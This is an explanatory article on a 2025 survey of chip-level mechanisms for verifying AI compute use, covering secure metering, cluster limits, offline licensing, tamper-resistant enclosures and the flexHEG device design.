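# "Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development" (2025) and chip-level verification of AI

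## Before the paper: why researchers turned to AI chips, 2020 to 2024

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, surveys ways to build oversight of artificial intelligence into the processors that train and run it. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, specialise in the arithmetic of AI models and include Nvidia's H100. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) that serves a policy goal. It might report how much work a chip has done, or stop the chip when its owner lacks permission to run it. The central question is whether a chip can produce evidence about its own use that an outsider could believe without trusting the chip's owner.

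Ten people wrote the survey. Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University, Gabriel Kulp of the research organisation RAND and Oregon State University, and Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety share equal credit. James Petrie worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The other six (Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Ankur Srivastava) are university researchers in hardware security. The survey describes what each proposal would need, how someone might defeat it and which questions remain open, but it includes no experiments.

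### Chips as a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds, and the original owner may never find out. A chip is in only one place at a time, and its maker can decline to sell it. Chips also matter more to AI than to most software. Researchers have found that each doubling of training compute lowers a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion, a relationship known as a power law. Developers responded by buying more chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, and a leading developer might use more than 100,000 H100 chips.

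The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for focusing on compute because it is necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. Large clusters are detectable because they need buildings and equipment too large to hide easily. They are quantifiable because engineers can count chips and operations per second. Production is concentrated because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia dominates their design, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies key manufacturing machines. A handful of companies and governments could therefore change what goes into nearly every leading chip. Rules for these chips would also affect few others, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

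Some of these properties may not last. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started chip design projects, as the survey acknowledges, and Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that concentrated manufacturing will not keep such governance practical for much longer. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that after one developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can usually match it for less and less money, because chips improve, training methods become more efficient and know-how spreads. Oversight that covers every developer able to build a dangerous model today could therefore miss later imitators with fewer chips. This weakens the case for using chips to restrict a capability permanently. It matters less for the narrower aim of checking what the largest developers do with the largest clusters, which is where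 O'Gara and colleagues want governments to concentrate.

### Export controls and reporting thresholds

Two kinds of policy gave researchers something concrete to verify. One was the US government's restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, issued in October 2022 and October 2023. Such controls work best at the point of sale, because after that officials have few reliable ways to learn who is using a chip or whether a buyer in a third country has passed it on. O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence of chips being diverted on a large scale.

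Wider export controls are one answer to smuggling, but *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that far-reaching controls hurt US chip firms and could drive supply chains away from American technology. If a chip could prove where it was or what its owner was doing with it, exporters might be able to sell it more widely. The 2025 survey argues more cautiously that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, but that good evidence could at least spare more countries from new ones.

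The other policy was the compute threshold. Regulators measure training compute in operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁰ operations a second and cross the threshold in just under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of peak speed.

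President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the survey appeared, though O'Gara and colleagues still use it as an example. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. That threshold was still in the Act when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026. He found that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

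### How a chip can produce evidence

Most of the proposals use digital signatures. A device holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the device computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then test whether the signature matches the message. Changing one digit of the message makes the test fail, and without the private key nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes.

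Attestation applies this to a device's statements about itself. Before it begins, the device creates its key pair and someone records the public key in a registry. The process then has four steps:

1. The chip measures something, such as the version of its firmware or the number of operations it has performed.
2. It signs the measurement with its private key.
3. It sends the measurement and the signature to the verifier.
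4. The verifier checks the signature against the registered public key.

O'Gara and colleagues prefer keys generated inside the chip, because if a manufacturer generates a key elsewhere and copies it in, someone could steal it while it is outside the chip.

A valid signature shows which device produced a message and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the message is true. If an attacker can feed a false count to the component that does the signing, that component will produce a valid signature for the false count. Several other components therefore have to protect the measurement before it is signed.

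One is secure boot, a common feature of personal computers. As the device starts, it checks the maker's signature on the firmware and halts if the check fails. Without this step, an owner could install firmware that reported false information. Another is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. Cloud companies already use TEEs to process customers' data without seeing it. An auditor could use one to test a model without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and without revealing the tests to the developer. However, existing TEEs have leaked information, and their extra encryption can slow computation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a small separate cryptographic module and a trustworthy counter might sometimes be enough.

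AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find bottlenecks. The counters record operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but the user can reset them. A secure meter would be a counter that the chip's owner could neither reset nor falsify.

Its total must also survive a power cut, or the owner could erase the record by cutting the power. This requires a monotonic counter, which can only count up and keeps its value when the power is off. Building one for an AI chip is difficult because a count of arithmetic operations changes constantly, and flash memory, which holds data without power, is slow to write and wears out with use. O'Gara and colleagues propose saving the total at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. For rare events, such as the activation of a licence, the chip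 could burn one microscopic fuse each time, leaving a record that nobody can reverse.

The keys and totals need protected memory that only a designated component can read or write. Some schemes also need a trustworthy clock so that the issuer can set an expiry date on each permit to use a chip. Otherwise, the owner could stockpile permits and use them all at once. Designers would also have to prevent the owner from slowing the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply.

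### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary chip security mostly protects the owner of a device, or of the data on it, from thieves, spies and malicious software. If a mechanism reports on or restrains the chip's owner, the likely attacker is that owner, who has the chip on site and can take as long as they like to try to break it.

Consumer products already use similar mechanisms. An iPhone blocks software that Apple has not authorised, even if the phone's owner wants to run it, and many online games rely on a security component in the player's computer to stop cheating. CNAS uses such examples to argue that much of the required technology is already on the market, including in chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. But a government that hides a large training run could gain a military advantage, which matters far more than an unfair win in a game, and it can afford a laboratory full of equipment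 to defeat the protection. CNAS concedes that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues take over three levels from Aarne, Fist and Withers:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A company that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by cheating might fit here.
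- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. One can imagine a state that has signed an agreement and wishes to seem compliant.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

Mechanisms at the first two levels rely heavily on the fear of discovery. A tamper-evident chip, which quickly shows an inspector that it has been attacked, can deter people who have something to lose from exposure, provided that inspectors can examine it. It does nothing to stop an open adversary, which would require a chip that resists the attack or disables itself. A claim that a mechanism "works" therefore means little unless one knows which of the three settings it was designed for. Experts disagree most sharply about verification between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board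 reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for a system in production at scale, to total impossibility.

### Earlier proposals, 2020 to 2024

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked at how AI developers could make claims that others could check. At the time, secure enclaves (also called TEEs) were available on general-purpose processors but not on specialised AI hardware, and the report urged industry and academia to develop security features for accelerators. It also asked at least one AI laboratory to account in great detail for the compute behind a single project. With better accounting, an auditor could notice that an organisation had more computing power than its declared projects explained.

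Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) turned the general idea into an inspection scheme. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) Chip firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and developers would keep a record of each training run so they could show an inspector how the snapshots were produced. Authorities would also track the supply of chips, because inspecting the known ones would be of little use if a developer had many others in secret.

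In January 2024, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, followed with a report on what they called "on-chip governance" (CNAS, 2024). They outlined a hardened security module that would block a chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. They estimated that leading firms could develop adequate versions in 18 months to four years. A RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, also from 2024, examined how hardware restrictions might allow the US to exempt some chips from export controls. It proposed licences that expire after a set amount of use, and fixed groups of chips with limited connections outside the group.

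More specific designs appeared the same year. Petrie published a firmware-based licensing scheme, and Asher Brass and Aarne wrote about verifying a chip's location. On 23 August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding programmable safeguards, called "flexHEGs", to AI chips. By December, another CNAS paper (2024) had described growing interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms as a way to ease the conflict between security, economic competitiveness and democratic values.

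### The workshop and the paper

The survey came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The manuscript is dated 2 April 2025 and appeared online as a preprint in May. O'Gara and colleagues had a ten-minute spotlight talk on 19 July 2025 at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The paper covers four mechanisms: verifiable training and inference (inference means running a finished model), verifiable cluster configuration, location verification and offline licensing. The survey is not an outside audit, because two of its authors had a stake in the ideas it reviews. Kulp had led the RAND paper, and Petrie had designed a licensing scheme and co-written the flexHEG report. But the survey is frank about attacks, and the six hardware-security specialists gave the policy proposals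 technical scrutiny that Ansari finds rare in this literature.

O'Gara and colleagues assume that large-scale AI computing must meet four sub-goals. It must be *governable*, meaning authorities can control access to it under shared rules. It must be *verifiable*, so that outsiders can check developers' claims about how they use their computing resources; otherwise competitors may suspect each other of cheating and race ahead. It must be *secure* against sophisticated attackers, and *private* enough to protect trade secrets and prevent harmful surveillance. They describe the shared rules as ones that democratic nations would agree on. That suits an alliance better than a treaty between rivals, which would also require states outside the alliance to accept the rules and the chips that enforced them.

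Protecting privacy conflicts with the other aims. An agency that can monitor or disable AI chips could abuse that power, and an intruder who broke into the agency's systems might gain the same power. The authors cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed for telephone equipment so that government agencies could listen to calls. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. To avoid a repeat, the authors propose monitoring only the highest-risk hardware, disclosing only narrowly specified data with the owner's knowledge, and perhaps requiring several countries to approve any update to a mechanism.

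O'Gara and colleagues say they aim to create tools that developers and governments could later choose to use, and they do not recommend that governments adopt any of the four mechanisms. They argue for starting early because a change to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, and manufacturers meanwhile keep shipping chips that lack the new features. For the same reason, they see more promise in methods that engineers can fit to existing chips, sometimes through a firmware update alone, than in those that require a major redesign.

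## The paper's proposals for measuring work, limiting clusters and licensing chips, 2025

To check that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how much work each chip did and which chips worked on the same model. O'Gara and colleagues address these separately, with verifiable training and inference for the work and verifiable cluster configuration for the connections between chips. A third mechanism, offline licensing, stops a chip from running without permission. The fourth, location verification, uses the timing of a chip's signed replies to estimate where it is.

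### Measuring a training run

Compute accounting is the simplest form of verifiable training. A secure meter in each chip counts the chip's activity, and the chip signs the total. The regulator then checks the signatures and adds up the totals for the training run.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak rate, 100,000 chips take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former US order. If the developer splits that run equally between two sites with 50,000 chips each, each site can truthfully report 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. Both reports can be accurate and validly signed without showing that the whole run reached the threshold. Adding up the operations on all of a company's chips could cause the opposite error, making several smaller training runs look like one that reached the threshold. The regulator therefore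 needs evidence of which chips worked together.

Adapting the performance counters that AI chips already have would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner because the firmware can access the counters. A more ambitious design by Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari suspects that each block would need more transistors than this once designers add defences against physical attacks.

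A total also doesn't show what the chips were doing, since climate simulations and financial models need a lot of computation too. Workload classification tries to distinguish AI training from other jobs by its pattern of activity. Frontier training, for example, involves very many chips that run steadily near their top speed and exchange data in recognisable ways. Ansari, drawing on work by Heim and colleagues, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips' cores and memory were.

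That result applies to cooperative settings, where nobody is trying to fool the classifier. Even there, the classifier could raise many false alarms. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were AI training runs, and the classifier erred on 5% of each kind, it would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that an owner with something to hide might also disguise a job's activity or divide the job among several providers. Ansari found no systematic tests of accuracy under deliberate evasion. Researchers still need to establish which measurements stay reliable when the owner wants to mislead, and whether chips can collect them without slowing down much.

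The most demanding checks concern the content of a run, such as whether the developer used a prohibited dataset or carried out a required safety evaluation. A TEE could perform these checks in private and sign the results. But developers spread frontier training over thousands of chips. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers of the model, and only some groups handle the training data directly. In data parallelism, each group has its own copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. A signed statement from one chip therefore covers only a fragment of the run, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a verifier could combine the fragments into a reliable account of the whole dataset.

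Ansari wrote in April 2026 that TEEs on AI chips did not yet support jobs that span several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. He took both points from the 2024 flexHEG report, so they describe the H100 generation, not its successors.

### Establishing which chips worked together

The two-site example lacks evidence of the connection between the sites. Verifiable cluster configuration would record which chips can exchange data at high speed. The same hardware could limit how many chips can do so, but O'Gara and colleagues would reserve this limit for cases where the risk of harm is high enough.

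One version is the *fixed set*, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND had proposed in 2024. A supplier assembles chips into a pod, and each chip communicates at high speed only with others in that pod. Slow outside links make it hard to combine pods into a large training cluster. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect one. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so engineers would need a way to replace broken chips that did not also let an owner add unauthorised ones.

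The *adjustable cap* gives each chip a cryptographic identity instead of a permanent set of partners. Two chips check each other's identities before they exchange data, and each chip accepts partners only up to a limit. A regulator could raise the limit for an approved developer. If it lowered the limit, the chips would detect the change at their next periodic check and restrict or cut their connections. Making the limit adjustable also adds a vulnerability, because an attacker who could imitate the regulator's instructions could raise it.

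Both versions need a component that can monitor the cluster. Data-centre management software has detailed information about the cluster, but the operator controls the software, and different data centres use different products. Individual chips and network switches might be easier to secure, but they can detect only the devices directly connected to them.

Encrypting all traffic between chips is one possible way to limit cluster size. Chips could then exchange usable data only if they held the right keys, so whoever issued the keys would control how many chips could work together. The keys could bind chips into a permanent group, or an authority could issue keys up to an adjustable limit. Developers also have a reason to want encryption, because it would stop a spy from copying a model's weights as they passed between chips.

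The H100 already has dedicated hardware to encrypt traffic over PCIe, the standard connection to a server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues think NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between AI chips, would probably need similar hardware. Without it, chips could challenge each other at random intervals to prove their identities, though this would probably be less secure.

The main weakness of cluster limits is that a few compromised devices could connect clusters that appear separate, whereas under a licensing scheme an attacker would have to tamper with every chip they wanted to use. Designers also have to decide how large a pod should be and how fast its outside connections can run. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

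### Training across distant sites

Any such limit depends on how much data separate clusters must exchange, and new training methods have cut that amount sharply. In conventional data-parallel training, each group of chips processes a batch of data, computes changes to the weights and shares them with the other groups before continuing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over typical home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

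DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each group take many steps alone before the groups combine their changes. Douillard's team found that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts communication about 500-fold, with only a small loss of performance.

By April 2026, Google DeepMind had used a descendant of this method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions linked at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, as Douillard reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026). In DeepMind's tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations of eight data centres, the new method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

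These speeds are below one limit already under discussion. Ansari describes a proposal, from a US Commerce Department request for comment, to keep communication outside a pod below one gigabyte (eight gigabits) a second. A frontier model has many more weights to synchronise, so such a limit might still slow a frontier run. But a pod designed around the needs of conventional training would restrict training much less than its designers intended.

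*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups that might use these methods: large companies that split a training run among their own clusters, and communities that train models together over the internet. Large companies have already started. Microsoft has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Nvidia has trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, across data centres, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

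The two-site example is therefore realistic. It is also the easier case for a regulator, who can find out who owns such large facilities and require one report covering all of them. The method fails if the rules treat each site separately or if the owner conceals the connection. Very large single sites will probably remain common for some time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run spread over a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will first build individual data centres that draw several gigawatts.

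Training over the internet is harder to oversee. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that contributors trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in return for rewards. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave during the run without approval. Participants exchanged heavily compressed updates through ordinary cloud storage, so their machines had no direct links for a cluster check to count. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained in a conventional data centre.

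Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run used about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the former US one. In December 2025, before the Covenant run had finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. The scale of internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI thought much larger internet-based runs were technically feasible but doubted that these networks could gather enough chips to catch up with frontier training this decade.

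However, internet-based projects are closer to fixed compute thresholds than to the moving frontier. If 20-fold growth continued from the Covenant run, such a project would pass 10²⁵ operations in about a year and 10²⁶ in less than two. Cluster checks could then still cover the most powerful models but miss some that legally count as high-impact.

### Licensing individual chips

O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to be less of a problem for licensing, because a chip needs its licence wherever it is and whatever it is connected to. An offline licensing system has three parts: a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that measures use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The chip needs no live connection to the regulator, so the scheme can work in data centres that are cut off from the internet for security.

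The survey draws much of its detail from a design by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. After secure boot, the chip would do the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the regulator's signature. Without the regulator's private key, the owner cannot forge one.
2. It compares the device number in the licence with its own, which stops the owner from copying one licence to thousands of chips.
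3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
4. It records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
5. It reduces the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose to measure use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. Every AI chip can count them, and many chips have several clocks whose readings the firmware could compare to detect tampering. Cycle counts reveal little about the type of work a chip is doing, but he aimed only to switch chips on or off.

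A 30-day licence would allow about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles, assuming 1.7 billion cycles a second. In that time, the chip in the earlier example would perform about 10²¹ operations, so 100,000 such licences would cover one run of 10²⁶. The regulator would have some control over the total before the run began, but would still need the application or other evidence to know whether the owner planned one large run or many small ones.

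Short licences let a regulator cut off a chip sooner, but they create more paperwork and use more secure memory. Petrie would record used licences in one-way fuses, and he guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each licence took one fuse, 100 fuses would last about eight years with 30-day licences. With Petrie's sample licence of 10¹⁵ cycles, which lasts just under seven days, they would run out in less than two years. Turning off the chip would use up the fuses faster, because in this minimal design the owner loses whatever remains of the current licence.

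Petrie wanted a scheme that existing chips could support. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the licensing check. He inferred from this that the chip has the essential security features, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. He estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Owners would have to install the update on chips already in use, and he suggested making warranties or permission to buy more chips conditional on installing it.

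The firmware version is vulnerable to an owner who physically interferes with the meter or the throttle. Petrie argues that such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That could be enough protection against smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends similar firmware controls on that basis, alongside ordinary export controls, to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. The firmware version is less effective against a government that wants to use its own chips in breach of a treaty.

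The regulator's private key is another weak point, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would also prevent one government from approving chips alone. Any one of those regulators could still cut off chips by refusing to sign. Petrie mentions an alternative that would avoid this, in which only a fraction of the regulators, such as two-thirds, would have to sign. O'Gara and colleagues leave open who should issue licences, how to manage them for hundreds of thousands of chips, and whether existing forms of secure boot are strong enough.

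### How close the mechanisms are to use

The survey does not rate the maturity of its proposals, but in April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point maturity scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems, and engineers could build "near-term" ones without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to a working system.

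| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-chip metering of compute | Requires R&D |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable in cooperative settings; near-term where owners try to evade it |
| Checks of a workload inside a TEE | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links, built into chips | Speculative |
| Limits on cluster size, through outside infrastructure | Near-term |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

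Ansari based the ratings on published work, not his own tests, and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. He found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and enforcement built into hardware, were among the least mature. Most of the mechanisms ready for use rely on administrative controls or on cloud companies' cooperation. A national regulator can demand these from firms under its authority, but a rival state cannot.

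The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers development alone. According to Ansari, the same report adds four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie thought firmware licensing could be in place within a year, since an update could reach chips that owners already had. He expected a version with stronger hardware protection to take two to four years because it would require new chips.

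## Tamper resistance and the flexHEG designs, 2024 to 2026

All four mechanisms in the survey fail if the owner can alter the chip or copy its private key. Someone with a copied key could sign false operation counts on an ordinary computer, and the signatures would still match the public key in the registry. Any scheme for hostile settings therefore depends on physically protecting the chip and its key.

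### Keeping the owner out

O'Gara and colleagues use four terms for this protection:

- *Tamper-proof* hardware is beyond the skills and budget of every relevant attacker.
- *Tamper-resistant* hardware costs more to break than some relevant attackers can afford, but others can still break it.
- *Tamper-evident* hardware does not stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
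- *Tamper-respondent* hardware reacts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Whether a casing is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on who is attacking. One that is tamper-proof against a smuggler may be only tamper-resistant against a government with its own chip laboratory. Attackers' tools, including electron microscopes, which reveal a chip's layout, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip, are also getting cheaper.

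One common defence is an enclosure that detects a break-in. Designers can run a mesh of fine conductors through the walls and monitor its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through. They can also broadcast radio waves inside the enclosure and measure the reflections, which change if someone makes an opening or inserts a probe. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that tests of one radio prototype had used only metal probes.

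Such sensors need power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is unplugged. A battery or a power supply during shipping would help, but a physical unclonable function (PUF) needs neither. Each enclosure differs slightly from the others when it is made, and a PUF measures these differences and computes a secret key from them. Drilling into the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key or decrypt its data. But computing the key may take seconds, and the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine a PUF with active sensors.

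The usual response to an intrusion is to erase the keys, as some commercial security modules already do. A chip without its key cannot sign false reports, but its owner might still get it to run without the mechanism. Preventing that requires disabling the chip. Capacitors, which engineers could add to existing designs, could discharge a destructive voltage into it, or a small charge could ignite a layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder that burns the circuits.

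Much of the research behind these protections concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. Nvidia's B200 chip, by contrast, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which an enclosure sealed against probes would trap. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing cooling air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, or circulating liquid in a sealed loop inside it and transferring the heat out through the wall. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips.

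Repairs are also difficult, because technicians cannot easily replace parts inside an enclosure that must stay shut. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Operators could install spare chips in each enclosure, at extra cost.

False alarms would add to the interruptions. If each enclosure raised one false alarm a century on average, a cluster with 100,000 enclosures would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 1% of the cluster each year. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for a single security module could therefore be unacceptable in a large data centre.

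When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four commercial devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current tamper-resistant enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters most when an attacker needs to open many chips. A state evading a limit on training might have to open thousands, while a thief might need only one to steal a model's weights.

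Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer less protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Nvidia did not claim that its TEE could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and in 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated commercial TEEs from other leading chipmakers.

### The flexHEG device

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to be a device that rival states could trust. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), developed the original concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), said that nobody should be able to bypass the device's checks without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, which opens with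 an overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

The device has two main parts. The *guarantee processor* is a small general-purpose processor with an open-source design. It observes what the AI chip is doing, checks this against a rule and signs the result. The *secure enclosure* surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip, detects tampering and responds to it. The tamper response would work independently of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely to destroy another country's chips.

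A guarantee processor could read the AI chip's memory or power use, but an owner might feed it false readings. For stronger protection, Petrie and Aarne propose an *interlock*, a component on the only path for data and instructions to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor could then monitor or block everything that passes, without relying on the chip's internal workings.

The interlock would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure. The guarantee processors would exchange the keys themselves, so they could identify which chips were working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, and that encrypting all the traffic to its memory would take about 11%.

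They consider the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, the most promising place for other companies to add an interlock. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary, but a card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 chips exchange data over NLink without going through the network card, so the guarantee processor would have to treat the chips as a group or read their memory to determine what data they had exchanged.

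### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example is a count of the operations behind a trained model. It addresses the two-site problem, in which each site can truthfully report half of a run of 10²⁶ operations. In their design, the count travels with the data:

1. Each AI chip starts with its power off for long enough to clear its memory.
2. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
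3. When the chip sends data to another, the interlock attaches its full log, which lists every contributing session and the operations performed in each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions already there, it keeps the higher figure.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

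In the two-site run, the log for the finished weights would list the chips at both sites and add up to 10²⁶. Several small runs that never exchanged data would keep separate logs, so the regulator would not mistake them for one large run. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the data chips exchange in training. The developer could give the regulator a signed statement that the total was below a threshold, without revealing the exact total.

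The method assumes that each interlock can measure its chip's work accurately. The method must also prevent an owner from hiding the results of one run in the "external data" for another. An auditor could inspect data in advance and sign its hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The interlock would then accept only data that matched a signed hash. Or the system could hold back new data for a set time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, someone would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting from saved weights.

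They suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate runs from working in parallel. This looks optimistic given training methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips can take hundreds of steps between exchanges. A few seconds added to each exchange would barely slow such a run. Preventing this kind of coordination would have to depend on another part of the design, which allows only small amounts of unexplained data and records the total.

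### Changing the rules

A threshold that makes sense today may be useless in three years, so the guarantee processor must accept updates. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, it would install an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. If four of five governments had to sign, no single government could impose or block an update, but any two could block one. Changing the whole system might require more signatures than adjusting a number within an agreed range.

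Owners might refuse to install a stricter rule. The device could therefore require a new licence at regular intervals, for example every three months, as in offline licensing. Each licence could specify the oldest firmware version the chip is allowed to run.

Governments would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Publishing a design helps outsiders look for such flaws, but they can miss subtle ones, especially in physical defences, which are harder to verify mathematically than software.

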